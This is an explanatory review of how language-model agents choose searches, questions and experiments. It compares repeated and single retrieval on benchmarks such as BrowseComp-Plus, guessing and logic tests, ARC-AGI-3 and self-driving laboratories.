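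On the hardest set, the agent that read everything used more than twice as many tokens as the search-and-visit agent but got about a third as many answers right. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be selective about what it reads as well as search repeatedly. Deciding which page to open is also a choice about what to observe, and a short extract helps the agent judge whether the page is worth the tokens.

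Their own system, Sieve, lets the agent restrict a search to titles, headings or dates and open a single section instead of a whole page. The default version scored 45.3%, 29.2% and 37.2% on the three sets, slightly better than the best search-and-visit agents, and used 21% to 51% fewer tokens. When the researchers removed the 25-word extract from each search result, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points, even though the agent took more steps.

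More searching would not have corrected every mistake. On the two Wikipedia sets, the search-and-visit agent and Sieve opened a relevant page and still gave a wrong answer on 48% to 60% of the questions. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because the marking required the reference answer's wording. On the hardest set, the main problem was finding the evidence. In 43% to 47% of cases, no page containing the answer appeared in the results.

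The comparison has some weaknesses. Tongyi-DeepResearch was trained specifically for long searches, so it may be worse than an ordinary model at answering from a single retrieval. Partway through the experiments, Wang and colleagues also introduced a rule for stopping early, and they could not recover every final answer on the Wikipedia sets. These problems are unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points on the hardest questions, but they could affect the 13-point difference on HotpotQA.

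### Supplying the evidence

The hardest set comes from BrowseComp, a collection of 1,266 questions designed to be difficult for people and language models but to have short answers that are easy to check. A question might describe a person by five characteristics without giving a name. The original test used live web search, which made it hard to tell whether a system failed because of its model or its search engine.

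*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find pages supporting each known answer, and 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. The final set has 830 questions, with an average of about six supporting documents each. Because the researchers knew which documents supported each answer, they could give a model all the evidence and see whether it still failed.

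OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it was given all the supporting documents. When it had to search for them, it answered 14.6% correctly with keyword search and 35.4% with a good dense retriever. Letting it open full documents, instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens, raised the dense retriever result to 43.6%. So GPT-4.1 could nearly always work out the answer from the evidence, but usually failed to find enough of it. Supplying the evidence also removed the misleading documents, so some of the difference may come from having less to sort through.

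Chen and colleagues also measured how many of the supporting documents each method found. The single searches used the full question as the query, while the two models wrote their own queries and received five results per query.

| Method | Results returned | Evidence found by keyword search | Evidence found by dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 5 | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| One search | 100 | 4.7% | 47.7% |
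| One search | 1,000 | 13.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1, 9 or 10 searches | About 45 to 50 | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, 22 or 23 searches | About 110 to 115 | 61.7% | 79.0% |

GPT-5's searches found much more of the evidence than a single search that returned about as many results. With keyword search, GPT-5's searches found more than four times as much as a single search with 1,000 results. The true advantage is probably larger, because different searches often return the same documents.

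But GPT-4.1's nine dense searches found less than a single search that returned 100 documents. A model that chooses queries poorly may do better to search once and read further down the list.

These figures do not show how much GPT-5 gained by reacting to its search results. It also rewrote the questions, which may have helped on its own because a long description full of indirect clues makes a bad keyword query. Some of its queries might have worked just as well if it had written them all at the start.

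### Scores and costs in 2026

Newer agents have nearly solved the original version of BrowseComp-Plus. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, tested three models with a system that searches long passages but shows the model only the most relevant extract from each. GPT-5.4 did best. Two of the tests used much larger collections:

| Collection | Questions | Documents | GPT-5.4's accuracy | Searches per question |
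|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 | 94.9% | 16.8 |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6.1 million | 51.3% | 41.7 |
| Version using ClimbMix, a large web collection | 57 | 553 million | 68.4% | 27.2 |

On the first set, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher by searching than GPT-4.1 did when given all the evidence. The lower scores on the other two sets suggest that finding documents in a large collection is still difficult. However, the sets differ in more than size, because BrowseComp-Wikipedia has different questions and the ClimbMix version keeps only 57 of the originals. With so few questions, the ClimbMix score could easily be off by ten points.

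Vuong and colleagues also tested Tongyi-DeepResearch, the model that Wang and colleagues had used. Without any search, it answered 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. In Wang and colleagues' study, it answered 6.9% correctly with one dense retrieval, so a single search added very little. With repeated search and the new system, it reached 80.1%, compared with 36.5% for the best search-and-visit agent in the earlier study. The two groups used different automatic judges, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the quality of the search tool seems to matter at least as much as being able to search repeatedly.

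The search tool also affects the cost. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus. With a dense retriever, the model scored 69.0% at an estimated cost of $1,440 for the whole test, or about $1.73 per question. When they let it search the raw text with ordinary command-line programs, such as one that lists every line containing a given word, it scored 80.0% for $1,016, or about $1.22 per question.

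Li and colleagues found that the second method often did better even when the dense retriever had already found some or all of the right documents, because the agent could search for exact words inside a document and check the surrounding lines. Finding more of the right documents was not the main reason for its advantage. The method may work only for strong models. When Wang and colleagues gave Tongyi-DeepResearch similar tools, it scored 22.2% on the hardest set, compared with 36.5% with a dense retriever.

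### When one retrieval does as well or better

Many questions do not need several steps. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed sequence of programs on tasks closer to everyday business use. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering with retrieval.) The fixed system rewrote the user's question, searched once, and sorted the results by relevance with a small model called a reranker. The agent could rewrite the question in any way and search any number of times, but it had no reranker.

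The researchers scored the order of the first ten documents. If only one document is relevant, this score is 100 when it comes first, 50 when it comes third, and zero when it is missing from the top ten. These are the results for a set of financial questions and a set from an English grammar forum:

| System | Financial questions | Grammar forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the user's own words | 45.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
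| One search with reranking | 49.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| One search with rewriting and reranking | 51.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Agent | 43.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 |

The agent did worse than even the plain search. However, it searched again in only 10% of cases and gained little when it did, since on average 53% of the documents in the second set of results had already appeared in the first. The experiment therefore does not show that well-chosen further searches are useless. The fixed system's advantage came largely from the reranker, which Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding to agents too.

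In a separate test of query writing on four datasets, the agent averaged 55.6 on the same measure, compared with 52.8 for a system that rewrote every question in the same way and 50.3 for one that used the original wording. This advantage came from deciding how to phrase a search, which does not require earlier results.

The agent also used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the fixed system on average and took 1.5 times as long. An earlier version of the paper by Ferrazzi and colleagues reports that the agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens for the financial questions and 3.9 times as many for the grammar forum. In that version, with the largest model tested, an automatic judge approved 95.5% of the fixed system's answers to the financial questions and 91.8% of the agent's.

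The questions in these datasets have between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents on average. When one good search can find all of them, a second search adds nothing, and the agent's extra tokens are mostly wasted.

### Later searches that rescued or misled

*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compared a fixed retrieval system with an agent on 120 open-ended questions about 46,709 government records from the Ming and Qing periods. Both systems used the same reranker, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the answers for both. The fixed system turned each question into several queries, sent them all in one round, and gave the model the best 15 passages. The agent received five passages per search and decided whether to search again.

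Another model marked the answers from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 4.21 and the fixed system 4.12, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.31 without any documents, so access to the records added 1.81 points, and searching them repeatedly added only 0.09 more. On a second set of 102 questions with definite answers, the agent got 98 right and the fixed system 94, a difference that could also be due to chance.

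The two systems had similar average scores but often differed widely on individual questions. The agent did better on 41 of the 120 questions and worse on 44. On 18 questions, the agent found the key document only after its first search, and it scored an average of 0.54 points higher than the fixed system on these. Those questions account for nearly all of its overall lead. On the other 102, the systems' average scores differed by about 0.01 points.

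Chen and colleagues traced what happened in two cases:

- **A missing edict.** One question concerned an edict relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month. The archive's software had split the relevant record into two passages, and the fixed system kept only the one without the edict. It concluded that no such record existed. The agent reached the same unhelpful passage on its third search, but then put the date back into its query and found the right passage on the fourth.
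- **A wrong total.** Another question asked how much customs revenue officials had actually transferred to Fujian province. The answer was 340,000 taels, a unit of silver. On its second search, the agent changed the question from the final amount to the total amount allocated. It found a later, separate transfer, added three figures together, and answered 1,100,000. The fixed system found the right record and another that confirmed it.

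The first case is weaker evidence for agents than it looks, because a programmer could prevent the error by keeping both passages. In the second, each document the agent found was genuine and supported the figure taken from it, but the agent had started answering a different question. This is a risk when an agent chooses new queries as it searches, but it can't happen when the queries are fixed in advance.

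Running both systems and choosing between their answers worked better than using either system alone. The average score rose to 4.36 when GPT-5.5 compared the two answers and their evidence, and always picking the better answer would have given 4.45. The drawback is the cost of running both systems on every question.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would give both systems the same model, search tool, number of queries and amount of text, so that they differed only in whether later queries could depend on earlier results. None of these studies does all of this.

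The Taiwanese study comes closest, because its fixed system sends several queries in one round. But the fixed system always received 15 passages, while the agent received no more than five on 52 of the 120 questions because it searched at most once. The agent may therefore have matched the fixed system while reading less on many questions. Each question also came from a single key document, so the agent had little opportunity to use one result to form the next query.

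In Wang and colleagues' study, the difference in budget was much larger and favoured the agents. On the hardest set, the one-shot system used about 2,000 tokens per question, less than the length of an average page in that collection (about 5,200 words). With the 58,000 tokens used by the best search-and-visit agent, it could have processed the first 512 tokens of 100 pages, which come to about 51,000 tokens.

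In the BrowseComp-Plus study, a single search returning 100 results with the best retriever found 56% of the documents that contain the answer. Several differently worded queries in the same round might have found more. A one-shot system with an equal budget would therefore probably score well above 6.9%, though it would have to pick out the right document from about a hundred.

Giving a model more compute also tends to change how much it searches. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller open models, at different levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest level, it made about two searches per question and scored 13.4%. At the highest, it made about 24 and scored 34.6%. Reasoning and searching increased together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the higher score.

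The questions in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and BrowseComp also favour repeated search, because they test whether a system can combine facts from several places. BrowseComp-Plus makes a single round of retrieval even harder. To find misleading documents, it split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the web pages they returned to its document collection. A system that splits the question in the same way will therefore find many pages that match one clue but do not lead to the answer.

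In Ferrazzi and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, one or two documents are usually enough to answer a question. Suppose 90% of an organisation's questions were this simple and 10% were like those in MuSiQue, where repeated search added 15 percentage points to accuracy. If repeated search made no difference to the simple questions, it would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. Using an agent for every question would then be poor value, unless the difficult questions were especially important.

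A system could save searches by searching once and continuing only if the results leave something unresolved. With the bakery question, it could easily tell that it needs to continue, because the complaint gives a serial number but no rubber manufacturer. The customs question would be harder, since a wrong figure can look like a complete answer. The bakery question would still require repeated search under an equal budget, because a system that had to write all its queries beforehand would not know the serial number.

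## How well current models choose what to ask

Repeated search helps only if the next query is good, and the same is true of an adviser's recommendations and an agent's experiments. Researchers have used guessing games, logic puzzles and simulated experiments to measure how well language models make such choices.

### Scoring a question

Suppose one of eight batches of seals is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Staff can pressure-test seals from several batches together, and the test fails if the faulty batch is among them. If they test four batches, either result leaves four possible batches, so the test gives one bit of information. If they test only one, they have a one-in-eight chance of finding the faulty batch, which would give 3 bits. Otherwise seven possible batches remain, a gain of 0.19 bits. Testing one batch therefore gives an average of 0.54 bits.

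| Batches tested together | Suspects left | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 either way | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 or 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 or 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 or 7 | 0.54 |

Halving the list each time finds the faulty batch in three tests. Testing one batch at a time takes 4.4 tests on average and can take seven.

A system can score low even when it chooses the best available test. If the test rig holds only one batch, no test can yield more than 0.54 bits of information. If the rig holds four, a system that proposes testing one batch falls 0.46 bits short of the best available test. Researchers call this shortfall regret.

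### Guessing games

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six recent models on a guessing game. One copy of a model saw between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked yes/no questions to identify a secretly chosen one. A second copy saw only the chosen paragraph and answered. The questioner had just enough questions to find the paragraph if each one halved the remaining candidates, which is two questions for 4 paragraphs and ten for 1,024. Any uneven split could therefore leave it with too few questions to be certain of the answer.

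Potash estimated how informative each model's opening questions were from the share of "yes" answers:

| Model | "Yes" to first question | Estimated information (bits) | Games won, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 | 55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.92 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 | 28 |

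Most of these estimates are close to the maximum, but they may be too high because they pool all of a model's games, and questions that split the paragraphs unevenly in opposite directions can average out to an even split. If half the questions applied to 20% of the paragraphs and half to 80%, the overall share would be 50%, although each question would provide only 0.72 bits.

The estimate for Claude Opus 5 may instead be too low, because the model often answered wrongly. In seven games it said that a paragraph about a person was not about a human being. If all seven mistakes came on the opening question, correcting them would raise the estimate to about 0.9 bits. But the model also sometimes chose poor questions. In one game with 16 paragraphs, four questions that each halved the list would have left one paragraph. Its four questions cut the list to 9, 5, 3 and then 2, and it guessed wrongly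 between the last two.

The questioner could also see every title, so it could have split the list evenly each time by asking where the title fell in the alphabet. The rules neither suggested nor forbade this. In sets of 64 or more paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol asked about the spelling of titles in 26% of its questions and Kimi K3 in 22%. Grok 4.6 did so in 3%, and the other three models never did.

The five leading models won 19 of 20 games with 4 paragraphs but only 22 of 40 with 1,024. In about 62% of the games they lost, every answer was right, but the questions did not distinguish the target from the paragraph the model guessed. Potash estimates that each question had roughly a 97% chance of avoiding this failure, whether the set of paragraphs was small or large. Longer games were harder mainly because more questions had to succeed.

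*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness when somewhat older models, such as GPT-5, played Twenty Questions. Their early questions eliminated most candidates, but later ones often failed to separate the similar candidates that remained. The researchers also gave several models the same finished dialogue and asked each to name the target. Stronger models did better, so some failures came from poor use of the answers.

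A program can take over part of the choice of question from the model. *BED-LLM* (2025) tested a method called Split, in which the program takes a sample of possible targets and selects the question that divides them most evenly. The paper reports that its version of Split, which adds a filtering step, did far better than earlier versions.

### Finding the missing fact

In a guessing game, almost any question rules out some possible answers, but many practical problems depend on a few particular facts, and questions about anything else don't help. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on problems that need at most one more fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many are left. It should ask how many she had at first.

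The models chose from a list of possible questions. In the logic problems, they had to find the fact that would settle whether a statement about an imaginary person was true. In the planning problems, they had to find the fact about a set of blocks that would determine the shortest way to rearrange them. The table gives the best result from any combination of model and prompt style, and the result for a simple program that searches up to ten steps through the problem.

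| Type of problem | Average number of variables | Best model | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 38 | 49.9% (o1-preview) | 99.8% |
| Planning | 46 | 47.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 93.9% |
| School maths, as equations | 3.5 | 99.3% (GPT-4o) | 100% |
| School maths, in words | 3.5 | 94.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 100% |

A model that could solve a problem did not always choose the right question to ask. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one version of each of the 1,150 logic problems when the missing fact was restored, but it picked the right question only 37% of the time.

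Li and colleagues finished these tests in March 2025, using models that are now old. Huang and colleagues extended the problems to include up to four missing facts and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Modern models solved the original style of maths problem so reliably that the researchers had to write a harder version.

The logic problems remained difficult. Models called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6% of the time, but when two facts were missing, no model identified exactly the right pair in more than 40% of problems. With three missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. They answered correctly when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask.

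### Designing experiments

QuestBench gives the model the rules that determine which facts are missing, but an experimenter usually has to work out the rules as well. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets language models run up to ten experiments in each of ten simulated worlds, each with a hidden mathematical model. Several of these worlds, such as the search for hidden signal sources, also appear in the tests of Deep Adaptive Design.

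For each experiment a language model chose, the researchers calculated regret, which is how far the experiment's expected information gain fell below that of the best of 100 random experiments. They calculated both gains with the true hidden model, which the language model did not have. A high regret could therefore mean that the language model had a wrong theory, even if its experiment was a sensible test of that theory.

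GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models, but all of them struggled in some worlds. Qwen2.5-32B predicted results well in some worlds even though its experiments were less informative, so good predictions do not prove that a system chose good experiments. Letting GPT-4o write and fit its own statistical models did not reliably help, partly because it favoured overly simple formulas.

Those results are also old, and later projects have used BoxingGym to test systems that combine a language model with statistical software. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) hides the task descriptions and variable names, which makes it harder for a model to rely on what it learned about the subject in training. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) leaves out two of the ten worlds because a language model simulates the human participants in them, so experiments there would reveal that model's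 preferences instead of a mechanism in nature.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) suggests that ordinary prompting wastes many experiments. Its system uses two trained models to choose each successive experiment in a series of biology experiments. One estimates how likely each hypothesis is, and the other simulates the results of a proposed experiment. A program uses both to calculate the proposed experiment's expected information gain. This system extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that received only a prompt.

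*CrashGym* (2026) measured decisions directly, because more information does not always improve them. A model called Luna chose actions in 24 simulated markets that were heading for a crash. Its choices fell short of the best action by an average of 8.9 points when it could only observe, and by 3.8 points when it could also run experiments. The true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9.5 points, and two other models completed too few trials for a reliable comparison. It is also unclear from the control tests how much Luna learned about each market, because using the tools and reading general information about crashes may have helped on their own.

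### Trying options with unknown payoffs

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each choice yields a payoff and a little information about that option. The learner has to balance exploring (trying uncertain options) against exploiting (choosing the option that looks best so far).

Exploring too little can lead people to settle on the worse option. Suppose seals last 90% of the time with grease A and 70% of the time with grease B, and staff try each once. There is a 7% chance that A fails and B succeeds. If staff then use B for as long as its record looks better, they may never try A again.

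*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) put descriptions of bandit problems and all past results into a language model's prompt, then let the model choose. According to *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), language models generally did badly on these problems in studies from that period, but could do well if the prompt included a short summary of the results. With a summary such as "A: 3 of 4 lasted; B: 6 of 10 lasted", the model doesn't have to count results in a long log. Part of the failure may therefore have come from misreading the log.

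The 2025 paper found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, chose better than other models of the same size from the same company, but were often slow or expensive. Language models could pick the best option from existing results in small problems, but did worse as the problems grew. They were more useful for suggesting a short list of promising options from a very large number, which a standard bandit program could then explore. The factory could likewise use a language model to propose ten greases to test out of thousands.

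Training can also teach a model to explore. The 2024 paper cites earlier work in which researchers trained models on records of reinforcement learning agents or experts. Those models could explore in related problems using only the results in their prompts. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that a system can learn to experiment by reading about other people's experiments.

### Games without instructions

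The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games, in March 2026. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what it controls, what each action does and how to win, whereas a bandit player already knows the options and what counts as success. *Schema* (2026) reports that each game uses a 64-by-64 grid and that later levels combine the rules in harder ways. Developers can practise on 25 public games, and the foundation runs its tests on 55 others.

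*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the scoring rewards players for using few actions. For each completed level:

score = min{ 1.15, (*h* / *a*)² }

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is a baseline from people playing for the first time. If the baseline is 20 and the system uses 20 actions to work out the rules and 20 more to solve the level, it scores 25%. If it takes 60 actions in total, it scores 11%. Levels that the system doesn't complete score nothing, later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

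When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system that finished every level with equal efficiency would score 62.7% if it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its actions. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input during a long game. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. But the higher score suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of earlier results, which a player needs to choose the next action well.

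The score measures more than the choice of experiments. It combines exploratory actions with those that carry out a solution, and it does not count thinking between actions. A system may also misread the picture, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. Even so, a system could hardly score 62.7% if it needed many more trials than people to discover the rules. The best model was therefore exploring unfamiliar games fairly efficiently by late 2026.

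### Stopping too early

A system can choose good questions and still answer before it has asked enough of them. In Huang and colleagues' logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When the models could ask one question at a time, they often answered too soon, even though the prompt stated that the facts they had were insufficient and that they must ask before answering.

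A poor first question did much less harm than giving up. Huang and colleagues compared cases where the first question was useful with cases where only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually finding enough facts differed by at most five percentage points. The more facts were missing, the more strongly a model's success correlated with the number of questions it asked. But this correlation is across models, and those that asked more questions may also have chosen better ones.

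In some problems, it is hard to know when to stop asking questions. With the seals and grooves in two sizes, neither measurement is informative alone, so a system that stops when the next question looks worthless would take neither.

Models often did better when they could spread the same total number of questions over several turns. But in the maths problems, limiting models to one question per turn often led them to stop early and guess. An agent that can ask again but stops after the first answer may therefore do worse than an adviser that lists all its questions at once.

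### Seeking confirmation

The other recurring fault is choosing tests that can only support what the system already believes. Suppose an agent suspects supplier C's seals and tests another hundred of them on the night line. Every leak may look like more evidence against C, but the old press would cause just as many leaks, so the tests don't help show which cause is right. A test is useful only if the two explanations predict different results, as they do for C's seals on the day line.

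None of the tests above was designed to detect this fault, but some found related behaviour. Gandhi and colleagues report that a model sometimes began with a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded evenly around the centre of the map, and kept it after further experiments. Models often predicted better after ten experiments if they had not been told what they were studying, perhaps because they started with fewer assumptions. *SlowLab* (2026) cites a 2025 study of gene and molecule experiments in which language models took little account of the results and did worse than standard optimisation programs. A system that ignores results may not be looking for confirmation, but it would be just as slow to abandon a wrong idea.

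General training in reasoning does not reliably fix these faults. In BoxingGym, models with extra training in maths and coding did worse than similar models trained to follow instructions, although reasoning models did better on bandit problems. Training aimed at choosing what to ask looks more promising, as in the biology system that calculated information gain. That system compares what each hypothesis predicts, so it would score the extra night-line tests zero, as long as the old press was among its hypotheses.

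It is easier to catch a model that stops gathering information too early when a program can check whether the answer is settled, as it can for a logic puzzle, where the rules are complete. The leaking pumps may have a cause that nobody has listed, so no program can make that check, and someone has to judge when there have been enough tests.

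## Choosing experiments in the laboratory

Most of the tests so far used games and simulations, where another experiment needs almost no resources. In a laboratory, each experiment uses up materials and may take days. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, so the whole system is an agent.

### The experimental loop

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle. Suppose the pump factory wants a rubber recipe that makes seals last longer, and it can vary the ingredients and the curing temperature. The loop would run as follows:

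1. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict how long each recipe's seals would last, and how uncertain each prediction is. It is usually more confident about recipes that resemble those already tested.
2. A scoring rule ranks the untested recipes.
3. Software turns the best ones into machine instructions, and robots make and test a batch of seals.
4. The program adds the results to the model and returns to step 2.

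This combination of a model and a scoring rule is called Bayesian optimisation. One common rule is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI = E[ max(0, y − b) ] = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here *y* is the recipe's unknown result and *b* is the best result so far. The second form applies when the prediction follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Φ(z) is the chance that the recipe beats *b*, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. If the best seals so far last 50 weeks, three untested recipes might score as follows:

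| Recipe | Predicted life (weeks) | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 50 weeks | Expected improvement (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1 | 84% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 48 | 6 | 37% | 1.53 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 1% | 0.004 |

The rule selects recipe 2 because its seals might last much longer than 50 weeks, although they will probably last less. If they last 54 weeks, recipe 1 is hardly worth testing, but if they last 46 weeks, it is the natural next choice.

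If the factory will use only recipes it has tested, and the tests are accurate, expected improvement is the value of information from one test, measured in weeks of seal life. Unlike expected information gain, expected improvement is close to zero for any recipe that is almost certain to be bad.

### The Robot Scientist

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), by Ross King and colleagues, describes an early system that compared ways of choosing experiments on the same machine. The Robot Scientist had to match each of several yeast genes to the step it controls in making certain amino acids. It grew yeast that lacked one of the genes and added one or two chemicals from the production chain. A chemical made after the blocked step can restore growth, while one made before it usually cannot.

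The test described in Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* covered eight genes, with 45 possible experiments for each, or 360 in total. Running them all would have taken the robot more than 180 days, so the researchers allowed five rounds, which took about ten days. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the program worked out what every remaining hypothesis predicted for each possible experiment. It then estimated the cost of reaching the answer if it ran that experiment next, and picked the experiment with the lowest estimate.

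This strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It was also competitive with people.

These ratios compare the cost of chemicals, not the number of experiments. On the university's price list, the cheapest chemical has a relative cost of 10 and the most expensive, phosphoenol pyruvate, 9,375. If an experiment costs the sum of its chemicals' prices, phosphoenol pyruvate accounts for about 89% of the average cost of a random experiment. Much of the hundredfold saving could therefore come from avoiding it. The threefold saving over the cheapest-first strategy is better evidence that the robot chose experiments well, because that strategy also avoided expensive chemicals.

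The task was also a rediscovery, since biologists already knew the answers, and the researchers had supplied a detailed model of the chemistry. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report in *The automation of science* that a successor called Adam generated and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, and that manual experiments confirmed its conclusions.

### How many experiments good choices save

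*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies that compared an algorithm with another method of choosing experiments. Its main measure is the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments the other method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

The review describes this as six times faster than random sampling, but the median covers every kind of comparison. Grouping the 33 factors it lists by baseline gives a different picture:

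| Baseline | Number of factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | Both 1.3 |

A grid spaces experiments evenly, and a Latin hypercube spreads them evenly with some randomness. The figures in the table come from different studies with different targets, so they do not show that these methods are seven times worse than random choice.

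One of the highest factors, 37.5, comes from a laboratory that made light-emitting nanocrystals. Researchers first ran 150 experiments in a Latin hypercube, and the algorithm then beat the best of them in four more rounds. The factor is 150 divided by 4, but the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments, so it did not reach its result from the four rounds alone.

The factor also depends on the target. In a study of 3D structures designed to be tough, the same algorithm and grid gave a factor of 18 when the target was the grid's best result, and 56 when it was the best result the algorithm found within a time limit.

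A formula in the review helps explain why demanding targets produce large factors. It takes 69 random experiments to have an even chance of including one of the best 1% of recipes, and 693 for the best 0.1%. An algorithm that can follow a trend towards better recipes may need only a few more experiments for the harder target. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the factor tended to be larger when there were more ingredients or settings to vary.

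People are a harder baseline to beat. The only listed factor for an algorithm against people is 1.3, from a simple problem with one temperature to set. The review also describes a test on recorded chemical reactions in which 50 expert chemists competed with Bayesian optimisation. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm overtook them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best possible conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' knowledge seems to have helped most before there were many results to learn from.

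The algorithm's advantage can also shrink as a project continues. A second measure, the enhancement factor, divides the algorithm's best result by the other method's best result after the same number of experiments. When the other method was random choice, this factor usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then fell as random sampling caught up. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports one laboratory's benchmark in which the algorithm's best value was still about twice that of random sampling after 100 experiments.

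The typical saving may be smaller than these figures suggest. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% included a benchmark, and researchers whose algorithm barely beat random choice had less reason to publish one. Only seven of the 33 factors come from studies that ran physical experiments for the comparison. Most of the others come from replaying records of past experiments, so the algorithm could choose only from those experiments.

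### Better choices and faster robots

Suppose staff can test 10 rubber recipes a day, a robot can test 60, and finding a good recipe takes 300 random tests or 50 well-chosen ones. Staff testing random recipes need 30 days, while a robot testing well-chosen recipes needs less than one. The project is 36 times faster, but only a factor of six comes from choosing better recipes. The other factor of six comes from the robot's testing speed, which would be the same if the recipes were random.

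To measure the benefit of choosing, a study must use the same equipment for both methods and count experiments or materials instead of days. The Robot Scientist test did this, and so did the better benchmarks in the review. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, instead timed each source of improvement separately. They estimated that automating tasks, running calculations faster and choosing candidates well together made a search for catalysts about ten times faster. Their experiments were computer simulations, so each source's share of the speedup could be quite different in a physical laboratory.

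Many impressive figures measure only speed. For instance, *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalysis project in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an AI agent needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. The agent saved a lot of labour, but this does not show that it chose better experiments.

### Language models directing laboratories

Unlike an ordinary optimisation program, a language model can begin with knowledge from the scientific literature. It is less certain whether it also learns from experimental results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by shuffling the results, so that real outcomes were paired with the wrong experiments. Performance did not change, which suggests that the models were relying on prior knowledge. Standard optimisation methods did better than the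 models alone, but a hybrid that combined a model's knowledge with a simple rule for sampling similar candidates matched or beat the alternatives.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) later compared a language model with Bayesian optimisation on a single robot that mixed dyes to match a target pattern of light absorption. The language model matched the target in fewer rounds. Because both used the same equipment, the difference must come from the choice of mixtures. But mixing dyes is a simple task, and without a shuffling test it is hard to tell how much the model learned from each result.

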